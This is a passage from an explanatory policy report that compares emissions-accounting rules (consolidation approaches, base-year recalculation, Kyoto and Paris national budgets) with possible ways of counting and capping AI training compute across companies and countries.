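| Financial control, if C consolidates the site | 6 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Joint financial control, 2004 rule | 7.6 | 2.4 | 1 | 11 |
| Joint financial control, draft revision | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

Under equity share, D's 7.6 is its own 6 plus 40 per cent of the joint site's 4. No company reaches 10 (10^26 FLOP) in any row, although the model took 11. In the last row, neither C nor D consolidates the joint site, so the total omits its 4 × 10^25 operations.

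Letting each company choose its approach makes things worse. If D uses operational control and C uses equity share, D reports 6 × 10^25 operations and C reports 2.4 × 10^25, and neither reports the remaining 1.6 × 10^25. If they switch approaches, D reports 7.6 × 10^25 and C reports 4 × 10^25, which counts those same operations twice. A compute ledger used for enforcement would have to require every company to use the same approach.

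### Microsoft, Stargate and Anthropic

Real AI partnerships are harder to divide than the site in B, because chip suppliers often own part of the developers that rent the chips.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held roughly 27 per cent of the new for-profit company. Microsoft used the equity method for its stake, so it recorded a share of OpenAI's profits or losses and did not consolidate the company. Suppose OpenAI trained a model with 10^26 FLOP entirely on chips that Microsoft owned and ran. Under either control approach, as the 2004 standard defines them, Microsoft would report 10^26 operations on its own chips and OpenAI would report the same 10^26 as rented. Under equity share, Microsoft would also report 27 per cent of OpenAI's rented operations. Its total across the categories would be 1.27 × 10^26, more than the chips performed, because it would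 count 27 per cent of the operations twice, once as supplier and once as shareholder.

Operational control raises a different problem for compute, because control of a rented data centre is split. In a power station, the company that runs the equipment also largely decides how much it emits. In a rented data centre, the cloud company manages the power, cooling and repairs, while the developer decides what the chips calculate. The 2004 test points to the cloud company, which has authority over the site. If a compute ledger adopted the draft revision's test and replaced emissions with operations, control would probably be assigned to the developer.

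The Stargate project, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025, publicly separated the two kinds of control. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility, while Oracle and the investment firm MGX were the other initial equity funders. Arrangements at actual sites have been more complicated. At the first one, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its investors owned the buildings, Oracle leased them and installed the chips, and OpenAI used the computing power. Emissions accountants have not settled how to treat such cases either. When a member of the GHG Protocol's working group asked about an asset with an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user, staff replied that a task force would look at such cases later, according to the group's minutes.

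Anthropic has rented chips from both Amazon and Google, and both have invested in it. In its annual report for 2024, Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic as a financial investment. Even under equity share, the 2004 standard assigns 0 per cent of emissions to an investor with neither control nor significant influence. Amazon could therefore have put billions of dollars into Anthropic and still counted none of Anthropic's operations as an owner, although as a supplier it would count those run on its own chips. A regulator that relied on equity share would have to decide which investments count as equity and update the percentages after every funding round.

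### Rules that start from the model

Both sets of compute rules discussed in the previous section avoid most of this by adding up the compute behind a model before assigning responsibility for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model built by a consortium is usually the coordinator, but it can be the consortium itself. If D coordinates the project in the worked case, it is responsible for all 1.1 × 10^26 operations, even though its stake is only 40 per cent.

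Casper and colleagues define formal partners as a single developer. If C is D's partner, their combined total is 10^26 operations, plus the 10^25 behind E's data. If C is only a supplier, the total is the same, because D must count what it buys. Partnership makes more difference when two companies train a model in turn. Suppose D trains a model for 6 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and company F then trains it for another 4 × 10^25. F could normally leave out D's operations because the published model is an open resource. If D and F had a formal agreement, all 10^26 operations would count.

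The partnership has to be limited to a single model, as a footnote in their paper implies. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rule that treated all partners as one developer for every purpose could put the two rivals in the same account.

### Rearranging ownership

The table compares the rules by varying the ownership of the sites while D trains the same model. It gives the amount D would have to report, in units of 10^25 FLOP. The middle columns again cover only chips that D owns or controls.

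| Arrangement | Equity share | Operational control | Count by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 7.6 | 6 | 11 |
| D cuts its stake in the joint site to 10% | 6.4 | 6 | 11 |
| An outside firm takes control of running D's own site | 7.6 | 0 | 11 |
| D sells its interests in both sites, rents them back and lets others run them | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Companies can easily manipulate equity share by selling shares, and operational control by hiring an operator. If D hired an operator but kept making the decisions, D might still have operational control under the draft revision's test of practical ability. Companies can also manipulate financial control through the sale and leaseback. One member of the working group raised the same worry about emissions, that companies could lower their Scope 1 and 2 figures by leasing assets they used to own.

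One option before the group would make that easier by putting a leased asset in the tenant's Scopes 1 and 2 only if the lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet. Accounting rules exempt many short leases from appearing there. Of 42 members, 13 preferred this option, 9 would decide by the right to use the asset, 12 would let the method depend on the consolidation approach, and 8 abstained. The balance-sheet option would be a poor choice for compute because the usual exemption covers leases of up to 12 months, and D needs the joint site for only 58.5 days.

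Counting by model is the hardest rule to exploit in this way, because none of these transactions changes the number of operations used to train the model. Its weakness is that it can be hard to prove that two pieces of work belong together. D and F, for example, could replace their formal agreement with an informal understanding, and F would then count only 4 × 10^25 operations under the principles of Casper and colleagues. The Commission's rule on reused weights is stricter and would still count D's work. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed standards will still have to deal with crowdsourced projects and federated ones, in which many participants each train part of a model on their own machines.

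A yearly cap on each company's compute would need a different rule, since it has to assign every operation to one company whatever the model. The advantage of equity share is that it would charge a joint venture's operations to its owners. Otherwise, ten developers could double their combined limit by setting up ten ventures, each with its own cap. But equity share would also let a developer sell 90 per cent of a data centre to a pension fund that trains no models and move 90 per cent of the operations into the fund's account. Operational control, with a named operator for every site as in the EU ETS, would be simpler to enforce. A venture that sets its own policies, like Nallo, would be the operator and report for itself. To stop developers from using ventures to multiply their caps, the regulator could give new ventures no cap of their own and make the owners transfer part of theirs.

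Even when compute is counted correctly, the wrong company can be held responsible for it. A consortium could appoint a new firm with no money and few staff as its coordinator, and under the Commission's usual rule that firm would be responsible. The case-by-case assessment gives regulators some room to look beyond that firm. For a ban, it would be safer to make every partner that funds, runs or directs the training jointly liable for the whole run, though no source discussed here proposes this. C would then have a reason to ask what D was training before it switched on the chips.

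## Base years after mergers, acquisitions and sales

Companies can gain or lose operations between reports. Suppose a cement company emits 1 million tonnes of CO2e in 2020, including 300,000 from an old kiln, and sells the kiln in 2026. Its next full-year report shows 700,000 tonnes, an apparent cut of 30 per cent, although the kiln still emits 300,000 tonnes under its new owner.

A company measures later totals or targets against a past year, called the base year. Recalculating the base year's emissions removes the false cut. The seller also takes the kiln out of its 2020 figure, so it compares 700,000 tonnes with 700,000. The buyer adds the kiln to its 2020 figure, which prevents a false increase. Climate Leaders' *Tracking Emissions Over Time*, guidance from a former US government programme, describes the aim as comparing "like with like".

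### What triggers a recalculation

The Corporate Standard of 2004 lists three triggers, which GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Full TWG Meeting #5* (2026) reproduces for the experts revising it:

- structural changes, meaning mergers, acquisitions and divestments, and the outsourcing or insourcing of activities that emit
- changes in calculation method, or better data
- errors, including small ones that add up

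Each of these changes triggers a recalculation only if it significantly affects base-year emissions. Organic growth and decline never do. If the cement company builds a new kiln or closes its old one, it keeps its base-year figure and reports the resulting rise or fall in emissions. Building or closing a kiln changes how much the company emits, while a sale only changes who reports the emissions. A company that buys a kiln built after its base year doesn't recalculate either, because the kiln had no emissions in that year.

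Outsourcing is less clear-cut. A retailer that replaces its own vans with a haulier's moves their emissions from Scope 1 to Scope 3. If it reports only Scopes 1 and 2, those emissions drop out of its report, so it has to remove the vans' emissions from its base year. If it also reports the haulier's emissions in Scope 3, its total doesn't change and the Scope 3 standard requires no recalculation, but its Scope 1 emissions still appear to fall. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #14* (2026) therefore asks whether companies should move such emissions between scopes in the base year too.

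### Rolling base years and mid-year deals

A fixed base year stays the same until something triggers a recalculation. The 2004 standard also allows a rolling base year, which moves forward at regular intervals, usually of one year. Companies that use one have less old data to reconstruct, but progress over a decade is harder to see. In the full working group, 41 of 47 members supported removing the rolling option as the standard now defines it.

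The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) takes an approach in between. Under its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2026), which takes effect in February 2027, near-term targets run for five years, and each new cycle starts from the most recent year with comprehensive data. A company recalculates that base year if its structure changes during the cycle.

Deals usually close partway through a year. Suppose company A emitted 100,000 tonnes in its base year and buys company B, which emits a steady 40,000 tonnes a year, on 1 July. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026) sets out two options. Under the "all-year" option, which the standard recommends, A raises its base year to 140,000 tonnes and counts B's emissions for the whole of the current year. Under the "pro-rata" option, A adds 20,000 tonnes to both the base year and the current year,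 which raises the base year to 120,000 tonnes, then makes the full adjustment a year later.

The pro-rata option fits financial accounts better, which include a purchased business only from the date of purchase. The all-year option avoids a second recalculation, but the data often arrive too late. In GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes, Subgroup 1, Meeting #12* (2026), 7 of 13 members opposed recommending a recalculation in the year of the deal, and all 13 supported letting companies wait until the next year.

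### Significance thresholds

The 2004 standard lets companies decide what counts as significant, but some programmes have set a threshold. The California Climate Action Registry, for example, used 10 per cent of base-year emissions, adding up all changes since the base year (Open Risk Manual, *Base Year GHG Emissions*).

SBTi's threshold is 5 per cent, also cumulative, and it applies to each scope separately. If a company sells two plants that each produced 4 per cent of its Scope 1 emissions, the sales add up to 8 per cent and the company must recalculate. Under California's rule, it could keep the old base year and claim an 8 per cent cut.

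The working group is also leaning towards 5 per cent. In the full group, 38 of 50 members wanted a standard figure to be recommended, not required. Some warned that a set number would encourage box-ticking. Others objected to applying it scope by scope, because a company with 2,000 tonnes in Scope 1 and a million overall would have to recalculate its base year over a change of 100 tonnes. The draft text went to the full group in August 2026, according to GHG Protocol's *CS Full TWG Meeting 8* (2026). The result will go into version 3.0 of the Corporate Standard, which GHG Protocol expects to publish in parts, according to its *Consolidated Standard Development Plan* (2026).

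### Selective restatement

Outsiders can't easily tell how often companies restate their base-year emissions. The 2004 standard requires companies to explain their recalculation policy, but not to print the old figure beside the new one. One working-group member said that large, complex organisations often go through structural changes every year, and others agreed. This suggests that recalculation is routine for big companies, though the evidence is practitioners' testimony rather than a count.

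Companies have an incentive to restate selectively, because they look better if they recalculate base-year emissions after buying a polluting plant but not after selling one. The standard requires companies to apply their policy to increases and decreases alike, but a company that expects to sell plants can still choose a high threshold for recalculating. Proving that companies do restate selectively would require the figures from before and after each change. In March 2026, only 10 of 14 subgroup members supported requiring companies to publish those figures, and six of those 10 wanted minor edits. SBTi requires companies to report each recalculation and the reason for it, and larger companies must also have an independent firm check the new figures.

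### A yearly compute cap at 90 per cent of base

No source discussed here applies base years to compute, so this example is an inference. Suppose a law caps each company's yearly compute at 90 per cent of its base-year total. D's base is 8 × 10^25 FLOP and E's is 2 × 10^25. D then buys E. In units of 10^25 FLOP:

| | Base | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| D before the purchase | 8 | 7.2 |
| E before the purchase | 2 | 1.8 |
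| D after, with recalculation | 10 | 9.0 |
| D after, without recalculation | 8 | 7.2 |

Recalculation keeps the two businesses' combined limit at 9 × 10^25 operations, which would otherwise fall to 7.2 × 10^25. If both businesses then continued at their old limits, D would exceed its cap by 25 per cent, even though neither business had performed any extra operations.

Sales cause the opposite error. Suppose D later sells E to company F, which has a base of 4 × 10^25.

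| | D's cap | F's cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 9.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Both recalculate | 7.2 | 5.4 | 12.6 |
| Neither recalculates | 9.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Only F recalculates | 9.0 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Only D recalculates | 7.2 | 3.6 | 10.8 |

If neither D nor F recalculates its base year, the total is correct but is split wrongly between them. D can raise its remaining compute to 12.5 per cent above the base-year level, while F has to cut the enlarged business's compute by 40 per cent. If only F recalculates, the sale creates room for another 1.8 × 10^25 operations under the cap. The regulator should therefore make both changes itself, in one entry.

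Such an entry needs no significance threshold. Companies use thresholds because reconstructing old emissions is expensive, but a regulator that already holds both accounts can move any amount between them. With a 5 per cent threshold, D could sell sites that performed just under 4 × 10^24 operations in the base year and keep the share of its cap that came from them. A threshold makes more sense for small corrections to data.

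The base year also has to be recalculated when the counting method changes. Suppose half of D's base-year operations used 8-bit arithmetic, and the regulator later decides to count each of those as three-quarters of an operation. D's yearly total would fall from 8 to 7 with no change in its work, enough to meet the cap of 7.2. Applying the new weight to the base year as well lowers the cap to 6.3.

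The pro-rata option would be risky under a cap, because D and E together could exceed their joint cap. Suppose E had used 1.7 of its 1.8 by the end of June, and D bought it on 1 July. D would receive half of E's cap for the second half of the year, which would raise D's cap to 8.1. With the 1.7 that E had already used, the total for the year could reach 9.8, against a joint cap of 9.0. A simpler rule would keep E's account open under its own cap through December, with D answerable for it, and merge the two accounts on 1 January.

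### Which records would have to move

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor in 2026 is a useful test. SpaceX's AI business develops the Grok models. Cursor makes a coding tool, has trained models of its own and also offers its customers other companies' models. Under the imagined cap, SpaceX would need at least these records from Cursor:

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Base-year training logs, for owned and rented chips | Recalculating SpaceX's base |
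| Cloud contracts and invoices | Checking the logs, or replacing missing ones |
| Chip types and number formats | Applying any later change of weights |
| Running total for each model, finished or not | Applying per-run limits |
| Operations since 1 January | Applying the current year's cap |

Operations that other companies' models performed for Cursor's customers would stay in those companies' ledgers. Records of rented chips could be the hardest to get, because the cloud supplier may hold the detailed logs and have no reason to keep them for years. If developers had to file these records with the regulator every year, a buyer would only have to combine two existing accounts.

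In emissions accounting, the working group's draft decision tree covers missing records. A company first looks for base-year activity data, such as fuel bills. If it has none, it estimates from a proxy, for instance by scaling back a reliable recent inventory in line with revenue. If it can't do that either, it considers a new base year when the change is particularly large, and otherwise discloses that it hasn't recalculated.

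Revenue would be a poor proxy for an AI developer's base-year compute. Suppose a developer earned $100 million in the base year, and now earns $1 billion and uses 2 × 10^25 operations a year. Scaling by revenue would put its base-year compute at 2 × 10^24 operations. But if it trained its first large model that year, before it had many customers, the true figure could be 10^25. Chip-hours from old invoices would give a better estimate.

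### Inflating the base year

A cap based on past use rewards a company for using more compute. Suppose a government announces in 2027 that 2028 will be the base year. D expects to use 8 × 10^25 operations in 2028. If it adds 2 × 10^25 pointless ones, its cap for every later year rises from 7.2 × 10^25 to 9.0 × 10^25.

This would be cheap. At the utilisation and rental price assumed earlier, 2 × 10^25 operations take about 14 million H100-hours and cost $28 million. If D already owns idle chips, it pays little more than the electricity bill, which is about $2 million for roughly 20 million kilowatt-hours at 10 cents each. A cement company that wanted to inflate its baseline would have to burn fuel and would probably have to store the extra cement.

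Choosing a base year that ended before anyone expected a cap would prevent developers from manipulating it. The standard already advises companies to use the earliest relevant year with reliable data. For compute, however, those early years have the worst records. An early base year also favours developers that were large then and penalises any that had paused training for safety reasons.

Another remedy is to use the average of several years as the base. If D inflated only one year out of three, its base would rise by a third as much. But averages work badly for fast-growing companies. A company that used 0.5, 2 and 8 × 10^25 operations in successive years would have a base of 3.5 × 10^25 and a cap of 3.15 × 10^25, 61 per cent below its use in the latest year.

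The working group wants to require a base year that represents typical conditions, and 43 of 50 members supported this. Some of them said that "typical" is hard to define and that no year is perfect. A typical year would be even harder to define in AI, where training runs grow so quickly. SBTi requires larger companies to have an independent firm check their base-year emissions, but a similar check on compute might only confirm that D's chips performed the operations. The auditor would also have to ask which model the operations helped to train, and exclude any operations with no plausible purpose.

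A rolling base year would prolong the problem. If each year's cap were 90 per cent of the previous year's use, D's cap would fall from 7.2 to 6.5 and then 5.8, provided it used its full cap each time. If it used only 5 one year, its next cap would be 4.5. D would have a reason to waste compute at the end of each year to keep its next cap high. SBTi's five-year cycles would create that incentive less often, in the years that served as the base for a new target.

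### Why a per-run limit needs no base year

A per-run limit compares a training run with a fixed number and ignores what the developer did in earlier years. A limit of 10^26 operations, for example, applies to D and E separately before the purchase and to D afterwards, and the purchase doesn't raise it. D gains nothing by running pointless operations in an earlier year. The European Commission's presumption of systemic risk works this way. D must take over only the running total of operations for any unfinished model from E.

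Even with perfect recalculation, a yearly company cap doesn't stop an acquisition from increasing the size of the largest possible training run. Before the purchase, D could use at most 7.2 × 10^25 operations in a year to train one model. Afterwards, it could use all 9 × 10^25. The total is unchanged, but the largest possible run has grown by 25 per cent. A government worried about single powerful models would also need to limit individual runs or stop merged companies from pooling their caps.

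### The Commission's one-third rule

AI law already has a significance threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies could adapt models without taking on a provider's duties.

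For D's model of 1.1 × 10^26 operations, the Commission's threshold is about 3.7 × 10^25. If company F modifies the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it stays below the threshold, but with 4 × 10^25 it becomes a provider. In percentage terms, the threshold is nearly seven times the 5 per cent that SBTi uses to judge whether two years are still comparable, but its purpose is to determine whether a modified model has a new responsible company.

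Both are percentages, so the larger the original, the larger the change they allow. F can add 3 × 10^25 operations to D's model without becoming a provider, though a new model trained with 10^25 operations would reach the level at which the Commission presumes systemic risk. The EU ETS instead sets tighter percentages for bigger sites. A compute limit could combine the two approaches by making F responsible once the compute it added passed either one-third of the original model's training compute or a fixed number of operations.

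The one-third rule is also easier to avoid if each company compares only its own work with the original. Three companies could modify D's model in turn, each using 3 × 10^25 operations, and bring the total to 2 × 10^26 without any of them becoming a provider. Under a cumulative test like SBTi's, the second company would exceed the one-third threshold.

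## National budgets under Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, used each industrialised country's emissions in a base year to calculate a five-year emissions budget, called its assigned amount. Comparing this budget with the country's emissions inventories for those five years showed whether it had complied.

### From a target to a budget

UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol Reference Manual on Accounting of Emissions and Assigned Amount* gives the general rule:

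assigned amount = base-year emissions × target × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes (Mt) of CO2e in its base year and had a target of 92 per cent of that level received an allowance of 100 × 0.92 × 5 = 460 Mt for 2008 to 2012. Only the five-year total mattered, so the country could emit 100 Mt in a cold year and make up for it in a mild one.

Kyoto targets ranged from 92 per cent of base-year emissions for most of Europe to 110 per cent for Iceland. The 15 countries then in the European Community pooled their targets. Germany accepted a much deeper cut so that Portugal could increase its emissions, and all 15 would comply if their combined emissions stayed within their combined budget.

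The choice of base year could affect a country's budget as much as its target did. Most countries used 1990, but Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia chose earlier years, before their planned economies collapsed. If a country had emitted 120 Mt in 1988 and 100 Mt in 1990, using 1988 would have raised its budget from 460 Mt to 552 Mt. Countries whose land and forests were a net source of emissions in the base year also added deforestation emissions to their base-year total, which helped Australia.

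Each country submitted its calculation for expert review. Once the UNFCCC secretariat had recorded the result, nobody could change it for the rest of the period.

### What a country counts

Under the territorial principle, a country counts the emissions released inside its borders, regardless of who owns the source or buys the product. A German carmaker's factory in Hungary adds to Hungary's total. The rule assigns emissions to the country with legal power over the source, since Hungary's government can inspect, tax or close the factory and Germany's can't. The rule does not cover international shipping and aviation.

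Territorial accounting depends on agreed borders. In the UNFCCC's *National Inventory Submissions 2026* (2026), Russia's entry has a footnote on the status of Crimea. If Russia and Ukraine both included Crimea's emissions, the two inventories would count them twice.

The IPCC sorts calculation methods into three tiers of increasing detail, which are separate from the accuracy tiers of the EU ETS:

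| Tier | What the compiler uses | Example: methane from dairy cows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National activity data and IPCC default factors | Number of cows × default emissions per cow |
| 2 | Factors specific to the country | Emissions per cow based on local weight, feed and milk yield |
| 3 | Detailed models or measurements | A model of the herd by age, diet and season |

Compilers should use tier 2 or 3 for the sources that matter most to the national total. Suppose a country has a million dairy cows and uses an illustrative default factor of 100 kilograms of methane per cow per year. With Kyoto's first-period warming potential of 21 for methane, the herd emits 2.1 Mt of CO2e a year. If local data then show that each cow emits 120 kilograms, the annual figure rises to 2.52 Mt, which adds 2.1 Mt over five years.

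The timing of that improvement mattered. If the country had the same herd in its base year and made the correction before the secretariat recorded its budget, the budget would also rise, by 0.42 × 0.92 × 5 = 1.9 Mt. If it made the correction afterwards, its reported emissions would rise but its budget would not. A fixed budget therefore encouraged countries to improve their methods early and discouraged later corrections that raised their totals.

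Kyoto also required each country to set up a national system by the end of 2006 for producing its inventory. The country had to name a responsible body and describe how it collected data, chose emission factors, controlled quality and approved the final figures. These requirements gave governments less discretion over a number they had an interest in keeping low.

When data were missing or a country hadn't followed IPCC methods, expert reviewers first had to let the country correct the problem. If the problem remained, they could recommend a substitute estimate, which Kyoto called an adjustment. If the country rejected the adjustment, the enforcement branch of Kyoto's Compliance Committee settled the dispute.

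Adjustments always worked against the country. They lowered its estimated emissions in the base year, which reduced its budget, and raised them during the commitment period. If reviewers cut the base-year estimate from 100 Mt to 98 Mt, the budget in the example fell from 460 Mt to 450.8 Mt, and the country couldn't recover the difference by submitting better data later.

### Kyoto's results

Countries filed their inventories for 2012 in 2014. After the last reviews, they had 100 days to obtain any units they still needed from other countries. A country that still exceeded its budget would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next budget for each excess tonne, so a country that emitted 480 Mt against a budget of 460 Mt would lose 26 Mt. It would also have to write a plan for returning to compliance and would be unable to sell units.

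*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) assessed the first period using the final data. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, nine emitted more than their original budgets allowed: Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Their combined excess was about 1 per cent of the emissions under the cap. All nine covered it with units from abroad, so all 36 countries complied.

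Together, the countries beat their targets by an average of 2.4 billion tonnes of CO2e a year. But Shishlov and colleagues attribute up to 2.2 billion of that to "hot air", the surplus of former Soviet-bloc countries whose emissions had fallen with their economies. Russia's and Ukraine's targets allowed them to emit at 1990 levels, although their emissions were already far below that when they negotiated the Protocol. A country that emitted 100 Mt in 1990 and had a target of 100 per cent received 500 Mt for the five-year period. If it emitted 65 Mt a year, it had 175 Mt left over without any climate policy.

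Two other factors made the result look better. Rules on forests and land use lowered countries' net emissions by 0.4 billion tonnes a year, and the surplus would have been a net 1 billion tonnes smaller if the United States and Canada had participated. Shishlov and colleagues find that correcting for any one factor would not have put the group over its limit. But if the three effects can be added together, they total 3.6 billion tonnes, more than the whole surplus. The study also doesn't measure how much national climate policies contributed, so perfect compliance is weak evidence that Kyoto caused large cuts.

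Canada's withdrawal from Kyoto shows the limits of the penalty. Its target of 94 per cent gave it a budget of about 2.8 billion tonnes over five years, or 558 million a year, but it was emitting around 700 million a year. At that rate it would have exceeded its budget by about 0.7 billion tonnes and lost about 0.9 billion from the next one. The government estimated that buying enough units would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and it announced the withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended.

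A deduction from a country's future budget works only if the country accepts that budget. Japan and Russia stayed in the Protocol but took no target for its second period. The amendment setting the second-period targets did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

Under a compute treaty, even a country that accepted the deduction would keep any forbidden model it had trained.

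### Self-set targets under Paris

The Paris Agreement of 2015 has no assigned amounts. Each country sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and chooses its form. India's target for 2030 is to cut emissions per unit of economic output to 45 per cent below the 2005 level. If its economy were four times its 2005 size by then, India could emit 4 × 0.55 = 2.2 times as much as in 2005 and still meet the target. One of China's targets for 2035 is 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. Converting that into an emissions budget requires an assumption about how much coal China will burn.

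Paris has no equivalent of Kyoto's 1.3-for-1 deduction for missing a target. If a country fails to submit a target or a report, a committee can take up the case, but its job is to help and encourage the country. According to UNFCCC's *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement* (2026), 52 parties had not submitted their new national targets (NDCs) by the end of May 2026, over 15 months after the deadline.

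Reporting is more uniform than target-setting. Parties file a document explaining their methods and a set of common reporting tables, so readers can compare the same source categories across countries. Industrialised countries do this every year. Others report at least every two years in a biennial transparency report, although the poorest countries and small island states may choose when to report.

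Building the capacity to report takes time. China Daily's *China submits documents on tackling climate change to UN* (2025) reports that China applied for international funding for its first transparency report in 2020, began work on it in 2022 and submitted it at the end of 2024. The first reports received by April 2025 covered about 75 per cent of global emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025). They did not include India's *2024 Biennial Transparency Report* (2026), which arrived on 30 April 2026, 16 months late.

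Among the large emitters, the position in late November 2026 was:

| Emitter | Last known inventory | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China | End of 2024, in its first transparency report | Second report due by 31 December 2026 |
| United States | 2024 | Outside the Paris Agreement; no official inventory for 2025 or 2026 |
| India | 30 April 2026, in its first transparency report | Second report due by 31 December 2026 |
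| European Union | 15 April 2026 | On time |
| Russia | 25 June 2026 | Ten weeks late |
| Japan | 14 April 2026 | On time |

The largest gap in national reporting is the United States, the second-largest emitter. It left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, according to Harvard Law School, three weeks after President Trump announced that it would also leave the UNFCCC. The UNFCCC withdrawal takes effect in February 2027, according to the environmental group EDF (2026), so the United States must still file an annual inventory. In 2025, however, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to publish one for the first time in nearly 30 years, according to CBS News' *The EPA didn't release its annual U.S. greenhouse gas emissions report*.

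The University of Maryland published a substitute inventory in April 2026. It used the EPA's methods, according to E&E News' *EPA stopped tracking emissions so this university stepped in*. Outsiders could do this because the methods were public and much of the activity data, such as fuel sales, existed outside the inventory. A university would have much more trouble reconstructing a country's training compute because AI companies hold the logs.

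Countries can also question one another's reports. In April 2026, New Zealand asked China about the lack of emissions projections in its first report, according to a record published by the UNFCCC. Such questions can expose a gap but can't force a country to fill it.

### Production and consumption

The territorial principle assigns the emissions from making a steel beam to the country with the steelworks. A consumption-based account assigns them to the country that uses the beam:

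consumption-based emissions = territorial emissions − emissions from making exports + emissions from making imports

A country's territorial emissions can differ greatly from the emissions its consumption causes. According to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency, Sweden's territorial emissions in 2019 were about 51 Mt of CO2e, while its consumption caused about 90 Mt, roughly 60 per cent of it abroad. These rounded figures imply that Sweden emitted about 15 Mt to make exports and that other countries emitted about 54 Mt to supply Sweden (51 − 15 + 54 = 90).

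Either method can assign each tonne to exactly one country, provided that, as with companies' consolidation approaches, everyone uses the same one.

Kyoto and Paris both use territorial inventories to track national targets. These inventories leave out the emissions from making imported goods, so a country can reduce its total by closing a steelworks and importing the steel. Consumption-based accounts include those emissions, but compilers have to estimate them from trade statistics and economic models, which often use an industry average for thousands of different factories. Compilers also can't rely on government inspections abroad, since Sweden's government, for example, has no right to inspect a steelworks in China.

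### Three ways to assign compute to a country

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues follows the territorial principle by making each government responsible for the chip clusters in its jurisdiction. Other rules could instead assign compute to the country where the chips' owner or the developer is based, though this comparison is an inference.

In the worked case, developers D and E are both in country A. Suppose cloud company C, which runs the joint site in country B and owns 60 per cent of it, is based in a third country, G. The totals, in units of 10^25 FLOP, would be:

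| Rule | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country hosting the chips | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Owner's country, by equity share | 8.6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Owner's country, by operational control | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Developer's country | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 11 × 10^25 operations, but B's total is 4 × 10^25 in some rows and zero in others. The developer rule works like a consumption-based account. B exports 4 × 10^25 operations and A imports them, so A's total rises from 7 × 10^25 to 11 × 10^25.

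The choice between a hosting rule and an ownership rule matters much more for real data centres. Only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, according to University of Oxford researchers whose data *The New York Times* published in June 2025. A hosting rule would put entries in about 32 national ledgers and leave some 160 countries with almost nothing. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of the centres that other organisations used for AI work, so an ownership rule would move most of the entries to the United States and China. These figures count data centres rather than operations, so they don't show each country's share of compute.

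Suppose an American cloud company runs chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. The operations would count toward Malaysia's total under a rule based on where the chips are, the United States' total under one based on who owns them, and China's total under one based on who the developer is. If each government chose the rule that suited it, all three could leave the operations out.

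Each rule also has a weakness. The hosting country can inspect the data center, but may not know what the chips are training or how much of the run took place elsewhere. The owner's country can order the company to cut off a customer, but ownership shares change easily. The developer's country can demand the training records, but the developer can move its headquarters to another country, which is easier than moving 20,000 chips.

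For a limit on individual runs, it would be safer to give the host country and the developer's country separate duties. The host country would confirm how many operations its sites performed and for which run. The developer's country would add up the run's operations and be responsible for the total. Under an annual national budget, each operation could count against only one country, and assigning it to the host country would be the easiest rule to inspect.

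The tiered methods used for emissions would help a government compile a hosting inventory. At tier 1, it could multiply its number of chips by a default utilisation. At tier 2, it could use an average measured in its own data centres, and at tier 3 it could use their logs. A country with 100,000 H100s running all year would report 1.2 × 10^27 operations at a default utilisation of 40 per cent. Across the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent, the total would be between 6.2 × 10^26 and 1.9 × 10^27.

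Kyoto's rule on adjustments would penalise countries for poor records. If a country had no logs, reviewers could assume 20 per cent utilisation in the base year and 60 per cent in the current one, so the country would appear to have tripled its compute even if its chips had not changed. An estimate based on chip counts also includes the operations that run models for users, so a budget for training alone would need tier 3 data.

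### What a budget based on past use would do

If each country's compute budget were set at 90 per cent of its base-year use, a country that used no compute that year would have a budget of zero. Kyoto avoided the equivalent result by exempting developing countries from emissions limits. A compute treaty could hardly do the same, because an exempt country could host the largest training runs.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Its data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, so the shares are rough. A budget based on these shares would give the United States about 20 times as much compute per person as China and about 140 times as much as the rest of the world. Counting compute by who owns it instead of where it is hosted would probably widen the gap,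 since American companies also run data centres abroad.

Supporters of basing compute budgets on past use could argue that it limits disruption, because existing data centres could keep working. The countries with the most chips would also be easier to persuade to join. But it would turn an early lead into a permanent allocation. Kyoto's negotiators tried to avoid that implication by stating, in a decision on emissions trading published by the UNFCCC, that the Protocol had created no "right, title or entitlement" to emissions.

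An equal budget per person would reverse the problem. Countries with many people and few chips would receive operations they couldn't use, much like the surplus emission allowances of the former Soviet bloc. If these countries could sell their unused operations, they would earn money, but the computing would probably stay where it was.

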